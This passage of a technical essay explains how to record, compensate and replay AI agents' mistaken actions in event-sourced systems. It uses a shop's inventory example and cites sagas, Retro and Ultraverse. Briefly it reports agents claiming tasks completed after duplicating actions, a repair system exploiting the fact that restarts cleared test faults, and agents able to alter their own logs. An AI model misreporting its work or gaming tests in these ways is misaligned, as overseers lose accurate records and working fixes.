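Databases also record intended changes before making them. Kleppmann describes how a database that needs to change several pages of an index first writes the changes to its write-ahead log, then uses the log to repair the index after a crash. This repair is safe because writing the same page twice does no harm, whereas repeating a refund could pay the customer twice. The intention record therefore shows which refund needs attention but doesn't make it safe to repeat.

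*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, classifies the crashes by how far the call had got. The refund tool could make the same distinction by appending one more event, RefundAttempted, immediately before it sends the request.

| Last event in the log | What happened at the payment company | What recovery can do |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | nothing is needed |
| RefundRequested | nothing, because the request never went out | abandon the refund or start it |
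| RefundAttempted | unknown | find out before doing anything else |
| RefundSucceeded or RefundFailed | as recorded | nothing is needed |

The third row is the unknown-outcome window. Extra records shorten this window but cannot remove it, because the payment company's change and the shop's record of it are still separate operations.

*L3M*, Amazon's agent runtime from September 2026, applies this order to every effect, saving the record that authorises an action before the action leaves the process. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a language that allows proofs about the code that runs, and they report that the runtime starts each authorised action only once. If someone kills the process, the next process closes whatever was open, as it would after an interruption. The paper acknowledges that a crash between an effect and the record of its result can still leave a call that the outside service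 has to reconcile, or that must be safe to retry.

The guarantee also depends on how the record is saved. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) distinguishes handing a record to the operating system, which protects it if the program crashes, from forcing it onto the disk, which is slower but also protects it in a power cut. Joshi's own harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls, only hands the record to the operating system. A power cut could therefore erase the record of an intended refund that the payment company has already paid, leaving the shop in the situation described in the third row of the first table.

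After a crash, Joshi's harness gives the model a placeholder result for each unfinished call, with a notice that the outcome is unknown and an instruction to check before repeating the call. The harness passed tests in which Joshi killed it before, during and after a tool ran. It still labels some calls that never started as "unknown" because it has no record to distinguish them from calls that did start.

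Recording the wrong outcome is worse than recording none. In another of Joshi's tests, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately returned the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished in all three attempts. An undo based on that result would have skipped a change that took place. A tool should therefore record RefundFailed only when the payment company has refused the refund, and leave the outcome open after a timeout or an interruption.

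### Finding out what happened

A projection can list every refund that has a logged intention but no logged outcome. Some of these calls will still be in progress, so employees can concentrate on refunds that have been pending for longer than a call normally takes. For each one, they or the software can ask the payment company whether it has a refund with that identifier, and append the answer to the log as a new event.

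Checking whether an action went through can fail if the original request is still on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured this with nine models in simulated services. When a call had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked first, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. They typically checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original arrived too. Refunds were safe to repeat in Li's simulation, so the duplicates came from other operations, such as emails and software deployments.

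Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this without a known limit on how long a request may take. A request might disappear, or it might take effect later than the agent is prepared to wait. Until it takes effect, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job in the first case has to resend the request, so it will also resend it in the second, creating a duplicate. The proof applies to services that cannot recognise a repeated request, which is the problem idempotency keys address.

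Waiting before checking works if the maximum delay is short and known. When requests arrived after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of runs, while waiting 60 seconds did so in 43%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Among the strongest models, 13% of writes ended in duplicates when the agent had no way to check whether the write had gone through, compared with about 30% when the agent could check but the service could not recognise repeats. Agents that could not check asked a human operator in 87% of cases. The simulated operator always knew the truth, whereas a real employee may have to phone the payment company to find out.

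An operator who guesses whether an action took effect can cause the same damage as an agent. In an experiment in *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several machines, the researchers stopped the agent's process after an outside service had saved a change but before the agent could record it. With a cautious journal, the software paused at the unknown result and let the caller retry after at least 30 seconds. Retrying produced six duplicates over six runs. In a second version, the researchers declared that the service could reconcile repeated requests, although it actually ignored the identifiers it received. The software then retried without pausing and again produced six duplicates. Retrying was always wrong in this test because the crash always came after the change. In practice, the operator wouldn't know whether the crash came before or after the change.

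In *KedgeFlow*, He and Yu (2026) take that decision away from the agent. Each change needs a single-use permission, which the gateway that makes the outside calls marks as used before it sends the request. If no reply comes, the permission stays used, and a later query can look for the result without resending the request. In their test, a retry after a lost response did not send a second request. However, the target was simulated, and they did not test recovery after the gateway's software crashes.

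The agent's final report cannot replace an outcome record. In Li's study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something. If the shop's agent had paid a $40 refund twice and reported one success, an undo based on that report would recover only $40 of the $80.

An undo procedure that finds RefundAttempted without an outcome should stop until someone finds out what happened, because both charging the customer and doing nothing could be wrong. Charging the customer is another call to the payment company and can fail halfway in the same ways. *Agent libOS* has no compensation function yet, but its design would treat one as a new operation with its own permission and record. The shop's undo likewise needs to log an intention before the charge and an outcome after it.

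## Undoing an action by appending a compensating event

The mistaken write-off is easier to correct than a refund with an unknown outcome, because event 3 changed only the shop's own records. The manager can leave event 3 in the log and append a compensating event, event 7, that puts the 60 units back.

### Reversing the write-off

1. *Find the faulty event.* A search by run, prompt version or software build leads the manager to event 3.
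2. *Read what followed it.* The shop has since sent the supplier order, reserved 8 units for order B and refused order C.
3. *Compute the correction.* An employee has looked at the goods and found all 60 units sound, so the correction is +60. If five had really been broken, it would be +55.
4. *Check whether anyone has already corrected it.* An earlier reversal would count, and so would a stock count or a manual adjustment.
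5. *Send a command with a reason.* The command ReverseWriteOff contains the number of the faulty event, the quantity and a reason, such as "agent misread damage report". The system checks that event 3 is a write-off, that nobody has reversed it and that the quantity is at most 60. It then appends StockWriteOffReversed.
6. *Update the projections.* The fold needs a new rule that adds the quantity in StockWriteOffReversed. The product page then shows 2 + 60 = 62 units.

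Two managers could both finish step 4 before either starts step 5. To prevent a double correction, a program can send the event store the number of the event that should be last in the stream. The code in *Changing something in the past ;-S*, a thread on an event-store forum, passes this number every time it saves. If a manager has read as far as event 6 and a colleague has since appended event 7, the store rejects the manager's append, and the manager has to read the stream again.

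The reversal should have its own event type. A StockReceived event for 60 units would also bring the stock to 62, but the purchasing figures would include 60 units that no supplier delivered, and the loss report would still list 60 units as damaged.

Dudycz recommends building the corrective command before anyone needs it, because without one somebody will eventually edit the production database by hand. Developers should ask the business how it fixes such mistakes today. There is usually a form or a manager's approval that they can turn into a command with permissions and a mandatory reason. Front desk staff and bulk repairs can then use the same command.

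### What the reversal leaves in place

Event 7 has no effect on order C, which stays declined, or on the supplier, who will still deliver 90 units and bring the stock to 152. Without the agent's mistake, the shop would have accepted order C, ordered nothing from the supplier and had 37 units left.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, worked out when a compensation closes this gap. Let S be the state before the mistake. X is what really happened, meaning the mistake, the later transactions and the compensation. Y is a history with only the later transactions. The compensation is complete, or "atomic", if both histories end in the same state:

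X(S) = Y(S)

In the shop, X ends with 62 units, a declined order and 90 units on the way, while Y ends with 37 units and nothing on order, so the two are not equal.

They are certain to be equal if every later operation commutes with the compensation, which means that running the two in either order gives the same result. Order B commutes, because taking 8 units from 10 and then adding 60 gives 62, and so does adding 60 first. Order C does not, because the shop refuses 25 units when it has 2 but would accept them if the 60 were already back. The reorder rule fails to commute for the same reason. In general, additions and subtractions are easier to compensate than decisions that depended on the wrong figure.

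When the two final states can't be equal, Korth and colleagues accept a weaker relation between them, such as both satisfying some important condition. The shop might require that it never promises more units than it has. Event 7 meets that condition even though it does nothing for order C.

They also set three constraints for any compensation:

- If nothing else has happened since the original action, the compensation must restore the earlier state exactly.
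- Other transactions may see the state before the compensation or after it, but never a half-finished one.
- If a condition held before the original action and the later transactions kept it true, the compensation must not break it.

Event 7 satisfies all three. If the manager had acted right after event 3, event 7 would have brought the stock from 10 back to 70. It is a single append, so nobody can see it half-finished, and adding stock cannot leave an existing reservation short.

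Developers often assume, without checking, that their undo code meets the first constraint. In *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing*, Even and Spelt used the proof checker Isabelle to verify that a graph editor's undo code meets it. One method in the editor adds a link to a node, and its undo removes the link. If the link was already there, the call changed nothing, and removing it would destroy someone's earlier work. The method therefore returns whether it added the link, and the undo removes the link only if the method added it. An agent's tool needs the same precaution when a repeated call has no effect.

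### Undoing several steps in order

An agent often makes several changes before anyone notices a problem. The usual model for undoing them is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for long-running database work. A saga splits the work into small transactions, each with its own compensation. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the full sequence as:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

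Here T₁ to Tₙ are the steps, and C₁ to Cₙ are their compensations. If step 4 fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁. Each step takes effect immediately, so other people may act on it before the saga finishes. A compensation therefore reverses a step's intended effect without restoring the earlier state. For example, cancelling a hotel booking releases the room, but the hotel may keep a fee, and another guest may have gone elsewhere while the room was booked.

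Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. Suppose the shop has 2 units, and an agent records a delivery of 50 that never arrived, then reserves 40 of them for a customer. The recorded stock is now 12. Removing the delivery first would take it to −38, which the system's rules should reject. Cancelling the reservation first brings the stock to 52, and removing the delivery then brings it back to 2.

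Automatic rules can make it wrong to undo events in reverse order. In the shop's log, reverse order would mean cancelling the supplier order before reversing the write-off. With 2 units in stock and nothing on order, the reorder rule might then immediately send the supplier a new order for 90. The manager should reverse the 60-unit write-off first, or switch the rule off during the repair. Chang and Geng's design works out the undo sequence from a graph of dependencies between operations, and that graph would have to include the automatic rules.

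### Compensations that fail, and actions that have none

In saga theory, once a compensation has started, the software must retry it, or resume it after a crash, until it finishes. The shop can meet that requirement for event 7, which is a single write to its own event store. It cannot guarantee that the supplier will cancel an order, and retrying will not help if the goods have already shipped.

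As with a refund, the log needs one event for the request to cancel and another for the supplier's answer. If the supplier refuses, the manager has to choose another option, such as paying to return the goods or keeping them to sell. The reversal of the write-off stands either way, since the 60 units are sound.

A compensating event can also be appended successfully but make the wrong correction. Dudycz imagines a script that tries to repair the hotel's tourist-tax mistake but enters a booking's correct total, 1,501, as its room charge. The original events are intact, so the developers can compute a second correction from the same inputs as the first. In the shop, a manager who mistakenly restored only 50 units could append another reversal for 10, provided the command's rule limits the total reversed rather than forbidding a second reversal.

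Some actions cannot be fully compensated. The University of Washington course slide *Compensating Transactions* gives firing a missile as an example, but also advises designers to have a compensation for every type of transaction. This advice makes sense if a compensation may be partial. For example, the shop cannot take back its refusal of order C, but it can call the customer and offer the 25 units. If the customer has bought them elsewhere, the sale is lost. Even and Spelt exclude input and output operations because they involve the world outside the database.

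An undo procedure needs a record of which event types have no compensating event. If it silently skips such events, the manager will see a completed undo and never call the customer. The procedure can instead add each one to a list for a person to handle.

### The clerk's discount

Correcting many records at once makes step 4 of the procedure, the check for earlier corrections, much more important. Dudycz gives an example from the hotel. Two guests booked four nights at 210, and the faulty software charged them too much tourist tax:

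| | Rooms | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty calculation, 14 March | 840 | 56 | 896 |
| Correction by Anna, a clerk, 15 March | 798 | 41 | 839 |
| Result of the pricing rules | 840 | 41 | 881 |

The guest had called to complain about the price, so Anna corrected the tax and, with a manager's agreement, took 5% off the rooms as a goodwill gesture. Four days later, the developers run their bulk correction. If it recalculates every booking affected by the faulty build, it sets this one to 881 and removes the discount. The guest receives a third price in a third email, and the staff cannot tell why it changed.

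Appending does not prevent this by itself, because a blind script can append the wrong total as easily as it can overwrite a column. But the log makes a check possible. Dudycz's code looks for a price correction after the faulty event and, if it finds one, leaves the booking for a person to review.

For a system that records goodwill as a separate discount event, Dudycz suggests a safer rule of skipping any booking where an event affecting the price follows the faulty one. This creates more work, because the booking that should cost 1,501 had breakfast added two days after the faulty calculation, and the rule would send it to a person although nobody had touched the tax. Developers could narrow the rule to corrections and discounts, but might then miss another kind of manual fix.

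### Whether to edit the log instead

After event 7, the shop's log permanently contains the mistaken write-off and its reversal. Some developers would rather remove the write-off.

Dudycz argues against editing the original event and compares the corrective event to an accountant's correcting entry, which leaves the wrong line in the ledger. The guest saw the wrong hotel price, and it may have reached an invoice or a tax report. If the log held only the right price, no one could tell from it why the guest called.

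In the forum thread, a developer called Rickard takes the opposite view and reports patching events "ALL THE TIME". Rickard's team sets up new servers with an empty event store. A program copies every event from the old store to the new one, changing, inserting or removing events as needed. Once the new system has caught up with live events, the team redirects users to it. Rickard recommends this only where the number of events makes it practical. According to another reply, Young's book on event versioning covers the method in a chapter called "cheating".

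Rewriting the log is most attractive when there are many errors. If an agent stuck in a loop appended 50,000 false events, compensating for each would add another 50,000, and every future projection would have to process all 100,000. But removing an event can make the remaining ones hard to understand. Without event 3, the shop's log would show an order for 90 units being sent while 70 were in stock, and a customer being refused 25 units when 62 were available. The causation identifier in event 4 would point to an event that no longer exists.

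Anna's discount also complicates rewriting. Suppose the developers change the faulty total from 896 to 881 and leave Anna's event alone. If her event sets the total to 839, the final price is still right, although the event now corrects a mistake that is no longer in the log. If her event instead records a reduction of 57, the new total is 881 − 57 = 824, which is too low because the guest gets the tax correction twice. A program that rewrites events therefore has to check later corrections as carefully as one that appends compensating events.

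When a regulator or a migration needs a clean record, Dudycz would copy the events into a new stream, transform them there and keep the old stream. For a cleaning schedule that has changed almost completely, *Oops I did it again* (Dudycz, 2023) describes another option, in which a single event marks the old schedule as invalid and a new schedule replaces it. The same approach could deal with the looping agent if its false events are in a stream of their own.

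The developer who started the forum thread needed reports showing how investment funds should have looked in the past, including changes that staff had entered months late. The team gave each event a recording date and an effective date, so a report can show either what the company knew in February or what it should have known then. This worked for values that later events replace, such as a fund's name, but not yet for late changes to a number that should have altered subsequent calculations. An event backdated to the time of the write-off could correct the stock figures in the shop's reports, but it could not make the shop accept order C.

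Appending a compensating event is the better default for an agent's mistakes because people will want to investigate what the agent did, and the original events are part of the evidence. Copying and transforming the stream is reasonable when the errors would swamp the log, as long as the old stream stays available.

### Agents that undo their own work

SagaLLM applies sagas to teams of language-model agents. Its worked example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a $5,000 budget. Agents propose itineraries, the user chooses one, and the system makes five bookings in order. Chang and Geng pair each type of booking with a cancellation, subject to the airline's, hotel's or railway's terms. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones, and the agents replan the affected part of the trip.

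The system saves the details needed to cancel an action, such as confirmation numbers and deadlines, outside the models' context. Separate validation agents check the plans and check whether compensations have left everything consistent. Chang and Geng keep these agents' contexts short because models tend to lose track of requirements in long ones.

The experiments, from March 2025, used four planning problems and four models. In one problem, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. An unalterable record of completed actions addresses this kind of mistake. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, though they also call GPT-o1's plan feasible. They give no success rate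 for compensations, and all four problems concerned schedules, so the experiments do not show how often cancelling real bookings would work.

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of undoing more directly, using agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair of at most 20 commands. The tools block any action that can't be undone or replace it with a reversible one. For example, they move a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

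Before a repair starts, the system records its state and computes a severity score from active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. It keeps the repair if the score has not risen. Otherwise a fourth agent undoes the actions, making no decisions of its own. The system places each action on a stack with the earlier state of the resource it changed, and the agent undoes the most recent action first. In one of the paper's illustrations, a bad software update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

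Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems, along with two reduced versions:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo each failed repair, then try another | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Try another repair without undoing the last | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

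Retrying without undoing solved only one more problem than a single attempt, so most of the gain depended on starting each attempt from a clean state. The percentages are rough because there were only 13 problems, but the difference is large. The system also solved nine of 18 problems in a second set of tests. In eight of the 18, however, it exploited the fact that restarting the affected components removed the artificial faults, whereas a lasting fault would remain after a restart.

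STRATUS undoes an action by restoring an earlier state, whereas event 7 adds a difference to the current state. Restoring is safe in STRATUS because only one agent may change the system at a time and the design assumes that every undo is exact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is hard for application data and outside services. The shop could not use this method because it cannot lock out customers while an agent works. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, finds that the evidence for such rollback practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

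*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) gives an agent more freedom to write the recovery plan but checks the plan more strictly. A planner agent combines seven permitted operations into a plan for repairing a failing service. A small trusted program checks the plan for scope and conflicts, and the planner gets up to three attempts. A verifier agent then approves or rejects the plan.

| Design | Who writes the recovery steps | Who or what checks them |
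|---|---|---|
| Dudycz's hotel | developers, as a command | the command's rules, and staff for the bookings it skips |
| SagaLLM | developers, who pair each booking with a cancellation | validation agents |
| STRATUS | software, which saves the earlier state before each action | nothing separate, because the design assumes an exact undo |
| *Rebooting Microreboot* | a planner agent, from seven operations | a trusted program, then a verifier agent |

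The shop could let its agent draft the ReverseWriteOff command. The command's rules would reject a quantity of 600 or a second reversal of the same write-off, but an employee should still inspect the 60 units before the shop accepts the command.

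## Undoing an action by replaying the log without it

Event 7 corrects the shop's stock only from the moment the manager appends it. A report on the stock just before that moment still shows 2 units, although the shelf held 62 sound, unreserved units. A retroactive correction also fixes the earlier figures.

Replaying the log without an action can produce a different current balance than compensating for the action afterward. Suppose an account holds 100 dollars, an agent wrongly withdraws 60, and the bank then adds 10% interest, leaving 44 dollars. Paying back the 60 brings the balance to 104. Replaying the log without the withdrawal gives 110, because the interest is recalculated on the full 100. Replay gives 110 only if the interest event stores the rate. If the event stores the 4 dollars that the bank added, replay also gives 104.

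### Fowler's Retroactive Event

The best-known procedure is a pattern called Retroactive Event, which has been part of Fowler's *Development of Further Patterns of Enterprise Application Architecture*, an online collection of drafts, since December 2005. For the shop, it works as follows:

1. *Find the branch point.* This is the place in the log immediately before the mistake. In the shop it comes after event 2, when the stock was 70.
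2. *Compute the state at that point.* The system can rebuild it by loading the last snapshot before the mistake and folding forward. It can also rewind from the current state by reversing events, latest first. Starting from 2 units, reversing events 6, 5, 4 and 3 gives 2, 10, 10 and 70. Rewinding works only if every event on the way is reversible.
3. *Correct the events.* Here the system drops event 3.
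4. *Replay the later events.* Events 4, 5 and 6 give 70, 62 and 62.

What happens in step 3 depends on what was wrong:

- *A late event* reached the system after others that should have followed it. If a clerk enters Monday's delivery on Wednesday, the system inserts the delivery at Monday's place in the sequence.
- *A rejected event* should never have counted. Event 3 is one if all 60 units are sound.
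- *An incorrect event* has the wrong details. If five units really were broken, the system rejects event 3 and inserts a write-off of 5, which leads to a final stock of 57. If the correction changes the date as well, the branch point is the earlier of the two dates.

To reject event 3, the system leaves it in the log and appends a rejection that refers to it. Every later replay then skips event 3. Because the rejection comes after event 3 in the log, a program has to collect all the rejections before it starts applying events. It also has to discard any snapshot that includes the effects of event 3.

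Fowler's sample code raises an error if someone tries to replace the same event twice. The shop needs a similar check that covers both methods of undoing. If the manager has already appended event 7 and a colleague then rejects event 3, replay skips event 3 but still applies event 7, so it adds back 60 units that were never removed and ends with 122 in stock.

### Correcting a copy while the shop stays open

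Rewinding the live stock table would show customers wrong figures during the repair. *Parallel Model* (Fowler, 2005) describes computing the alternative state separately, either in a second copy of the application with its own database, or inside the same application with a temporary data store, often in memory. A separate copy needs no changes to the application, and developers can run different code in it, but they then need other software to bring the results back.

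Bringing the corrections back from the copy means finding every way it differs from the live state and updating the live state to match. To avoid comparing everything, Fowler suggests tracking what the replayed events affected. He also suggests saving the resulting changes as events. The shop's task is simpler because its stock table is a projection. The shop can build a second table from the corrected log, let it catch up with any orders that arrived in the meantime, and switch the product page over to it.

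Replaying the log without an event may produce an impossible state. In the earlier example, a shop had 2 units and its agent reserved 40 from a delivery that never arrived. Replay without the delivery gives −38, because it applies the reservation without checking the stock again. The manager shouldn't hide this number or round it up to zero, since it shows how many units the shop has promised but doesn't have. Someone then has to decide whether to buy more stock or leave the reservation unfilled.

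Fowler had rarely seen the pattern used, though he had seen it used for accounts. The pattern needs event sourcing plus either reversible events or parallel models, and developers seldom know early on that they will want it. Fowler suggests limiting it to parts of a system with little outside impact, or to the current week or month, before the books close.

### Replaying events or running the commands again

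Replaying the recorded events without event 3 leaves order C declined, whereas re-executing the commands without the write-off lets the shop accept it.

| Step | Replay of the recorded events | Stock | Re-execution of the commands | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 units received | 100 | 100 units received | 100 |
| 2 | order A reserves 30 | 70 | order A reserves 30 | 70 |
| 3 | left out | 70 | left out | 70 |
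| 4 | supplier order for 90 stays on record | 70 | no supplier order, as stock is not below 20 | 70 |
| 5 | order B reserves 8 | 62 | order B reserves 8 | 62 |
| 6 | order C stays declined | 62 | order C reserves 25 | 37 |

The product page should show 62, because the shop can sell that many units. If it showed 37, the shop would be holding back 25 units for a customer who has no reservation, and its records would lack an order that the supplier is about to deliver.

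The 37 helps measure the damage. The manager can compare the two histories to decide whom to call, and an insurer or the agent's supplier might want the comparison too.

Developers can get the second answer unintentionally if processing an event runs business logic, as in Fowler's 2005 design. For example, if processing an OrderPlaced event includes deciding whether to accept the order, replaying the log would make that decision again and accept order C. Anyone who plans to undo actions by replay therefore needs to know which decisions the log stores as results and which ones the code makes again.

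*Eventsourcing Patterns* (Verraes, 2019) recommends storing decisions as events. A decision recalculated with corrected code or data may be better than the original, but the original is the one that had consequences. Showing the recalculated decision as history would misrepresent what happened. Event 6 follows this advice by recording the refusal itself.

### Decisions that cannot be recomputed

Some decisions are calculations that anyone with the inputs can repeat, such as the tourist tax in Dudycz's hotel. The rate for two guests was 9 a night in March and 14 a night in April. Five March nights and two April nights come to 73, so the recorded 98 was wrong.

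*R3* (Li, Kraft and colleagues, 2023) describes an online shop that retroactively doubles the price of an item and recalculates its past orders. The software can work out the new totals, but not which customers would still have bought the item at the higher price. The figure of 37 in the stock example similarly assumes that customer C would not have cancelled.

A model's decisions have the same problem. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and the operator may have replaced the model since. The system can reuse a recorded answer if the input is unchanged, but it has no recorded answer for a changed input. Suppose the shop's agent later read the stock figure of 2 and decided to advertise a substitute product. In the corrected history, it would have read 62, and nobody knows what it would have decided.

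Fowler describes this difficulty for a program's queries to outside systems. When a replay includes something that never happened, someone has to supply a reasonable reply in advance. The shop could get a reply by calling the model again with the corrected stock figure. That might be good enough for estimating the damage, but the shop should not store the reply as its agent's decision.

### Finding the decisions that relied on a mistake

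The shop can replay all six events. A large company would rather replay only the events the mistake affected, but it is hard to be sure which those are. Fowler warns that skipping other customers' orders could make a full lorry appear to have space.

Causation identifiers don't capture the refusal of order C, so the system also has to record the data read in making each decision. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that records this information for a whole Linux computer in order to undo an attacker's changes while keeping everybody else's work.

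During normal operation, Retro records an action history graph. The graph contains files and running programs, and it links each action to whatever the action read and wrote. Retro also keeps copies of the files from earlier times. After an attack, the repair goes as follows:

1. The administrator identifies the attacker's first action, such as a network connection.
2. Retro restores the files which that action changed to an earlier copy, and replaces the action with one that does nothing.
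3. It repeats the legitimate changes that other programs later made to those files.
4. For each later action that read one of the files, it compares the repaired input with the original input.
5. If the two are equivalent, it leaves that action's results alone. If they differ, it runs the action again and then checks whatever depended on the new results.

Step 4 keeps the repair small. Every login reads the system's password file, so if an attacker adds an account to that file, every later login appears to depend on the attack. But Alice's login needs only her own entry. Retro can rerun just the function that looks up that entry, find that the result is unchanged, and skip rerunning the rest of the login.

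The shop could do the same if it recorded the question behind each decision:

| Decision | Question | Original answer | Answer without the write-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplier order | is the stock below 20? | yes (10) | no (70) |
| order B | are there at least 8 units? | yes (10) | yes (70) |
| order C | are there at least 25 units? | no (2) | yes (62) |

All three decisions used a wrong stock figure, but only the supplier order and order C would have been different with the correct one. If the shop recorded only that each decision had used the stock figure, it would have to review order B as well.

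### What Retro repaired and what it cost

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks and accidents. Two were real attacks on a computer they had left open to intruders, two were difficult cases of their own, and six came from the evaluation of an earlier system, Taser. Retro repaired the damage in all ten while keeping legitimate changes. None of Taser's policies handled all six of its own cases correctly. Depending on the policy, Taser removed legitimate work or missed part of an attack.

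According to the paper's summary, six of the ten repairs needed no help from the user. Two needed the user to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed the user to redo some work by hand. But the detailed results show that the user was asked one question after a password attack that seems to be among the six, so the correct number may be five.

Comparing inputs greatly reduced the amount of repair in some cases. To undo the password attack, Retro repaired 7 programs, functions and files, compared with 724 when it treated every dependency as real. Comparing inputs did not help when the attacker had replaced the program that handles remote logins, because all later logins then depended on the attack. Retro prompted the administrator to redo each session. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system, where the administrator might inspect the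 affected files instead.

Retro's recording slows the machine and takes up a lot of disk space. On a single processor core, a website for submitting conference papers ran with 35% overhead and produced about 4 GB of logs a day. Heavier workloads, such as continuously compiling the Linux kernel, had 89–127% overhead and produced 100–150 GB a day. A 2 TB disk would therefore hold more than a year of history for the website but only about two weeks for the heavier workloads. An administrator who discovers an attack after Retro has deleted the relevant logs cannot undo it this way.

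A small repair took 0.3 seconds by itself and 4.7 seconds when the log was about 10,000 times larger, so repair time depended mostly on how much the attack had affected.

One difficult case shows how re-execution can cause new damage. An attacker created an account, and the administrator later created one for Alice. Linux gives each account a number, and the command that added Alice chose hers based on which accounts already existed. Without the attacker's account, rerunning the command would give Alice a different number, and Retro would then have to rerun everything she had done. Kim and colleagues changed the procedure to try adding Alice under her old number first.

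A shop could use the same approach to re-execute part of its history. It would keep each recorded result that is still valid under the corrected data, such as order B's reservation, and make a new decision only where the old one is no longer valid.

Retro assumes that the attacker has not altered Retro's logs or the core of the operating system. An agent with full administrator rights could alter both, so the logs would need to be stored where the agent cannot change them.

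### Email servers, patched programs and connected services

Aaron Brown and David Patterson built an undo system for email in 2003, aimed at mistakes by the people who run a mail server. Their *Undo for Operators* turns everything users do, such as delivering or deleting a message, into "verbs", which are close to what this field now calls commands. The operator returns the server to an earlier point, repairs the mistake and runs the users' verbs again, so users keep the mail that has arrived since that point.

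Verbs are easier to replay than file changes because they still make sense on a repaired server. For example, a command to deliver a message works even if the operator has since moved the mailbox. However, Kim and colleagues point out that the method cannot deal with someone who bypasses the verbs, such as by guessing the administrator's password and logging in directly. An agent that edits the shop's database directly bypasses the event log in the same way.

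Kim and colleagues also proposed applying security patches retroactively. An administrator would rerun affected computations with the corrected program instead of looking for the attack, and any attack that relied on the flaw would fail. Warp (2011) did this for web applications, and course notes from the University of Washington list it under replay with different code. The approach would also suit an agent's tool with a faulty check. If the write-off tool should have required a photograph of the damage, the shop could rerun past write-off commands under the new rule and see which ones fail. The shop would then need to inspect those write-offs, since some will have been correct.

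Retro could repair only one computer and relied on compensating actions for everything outside it. Aire (2013) extended recovery to web services that exchange data. Each service repairs its own state and sends corrections to the others. The services don't all have to be available at once, so for a while some still hold data that others have already corrected. This would help with the shop's order for 90 units only if the supplier took part.

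### Replaying a database's history

Recent systems apply the same ideas to databases, where the software can identify which tables, columns and rows each command uses. If commands Q₁ to Qₙ have run and Qₖ was a mistake, *Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) requires the repaired database to match the result of restoring the state after Qₖ₋₁ and then running Qₖ₊₁ to Qₙ in their original order.

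Ultraverse can undo a command without rerunning every later one. It reruns only commands that depend on the removed one. A later command depends on an earlier one if it reads or writes a column that the earlier one wrote, directly or through a chain of other commands. Of these, Ultraverse skips the commands that touch only unrelated rows. In the paper's banking example, an attacker transfers 100 dollars from Alice to Bob. Undoing the transfer requires recomputing Alice's monthly statement, but not rerunning the commands that set up Charlie's account.

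The replay can also stop early if the data returns to its original state. Suppose a fault gives Alice the wrong type of reward points, and she later picks another type herself. Once the replay reaches her choice, the table matches what it was at that point in the original run, so nothing after that can differ. Ultraverse detects this by comparing a short fingerprint of each table with the one it saved during the original run. Ultraverse was 10.5 to 693.3 times faster than rolling back the MariaDB database and replaying everything.

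Replaying database commands alone can give wrong results, because part of the calculation happens in the application. Suppose Alice has 100 dollars, an attacker transfers 50 out of her account, and she then sends 10 to a friend. The web application reads her balance as 50, subtracts 10 and tells the database to set the balance to 40. Replaying the commands without the attacker's transfer still sets her balance to 40, although it should be 90.

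In the 2022 version, developers avoid this by writing the application's logic as database procedures, which Ultraverse can rerun. During a replay, this version also returns the recorded values for random numbers and the current time. A later version, *Ultraverse* (2025), automatically translates existing application code into database procedures, and was 7.7 to 291 times faster than the systems it was compared with.

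Li and colleagues designed R3 mainly for testing. It records the requests that reach an application and can replay them in a test environment, with corrected code or with chosen requests left out. Recording added less than 0.1% overhead for the complex transactions of a standard order-processing benchmark and up to 25% for simple lookups. The logs took up 42 to 100 bytes per request, far less than Retro's, because R3 records whole transactions instead of every file access.

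The education platform Moodle sometimes subscribed a user to the same forum twice. Its developers first tried to fix this by combining two database transactions into one. Li and colleagues replayed recorded requests against that fix and found that duplicates could still occur. R3 completed such tests in 11% to 78% of the time the original requests had taken by skipping unrelated types of request.

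R3 requires an application to store all shared data in a database and to give the same output whenever it gets the same input and data. An application that calls a language model does not meet the second condition unless the developers save the model's replies and reuse them during the rerun. R3 also assumes that calls to outside services are safe to repeat. Li and colleagues only propose correcting the live database this way, and they expect it to need human judgement.

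An earlier event-sourced platform, presented in *Retro-λ* (Meißner, Erb and colleagues, 2018), is closer to the shop's design and has retroactive computing built in. According to Li and colleagues, it handles only a single isolated service that does one thing at a time, and it has no transactions.

### Keeping two dates

A retroactive correction, like rewriting the log, makes event 4 hard to explain. To understand why the shop ordered more goods, someone needs to know both the stock figure when the rule ran and what it should have been.

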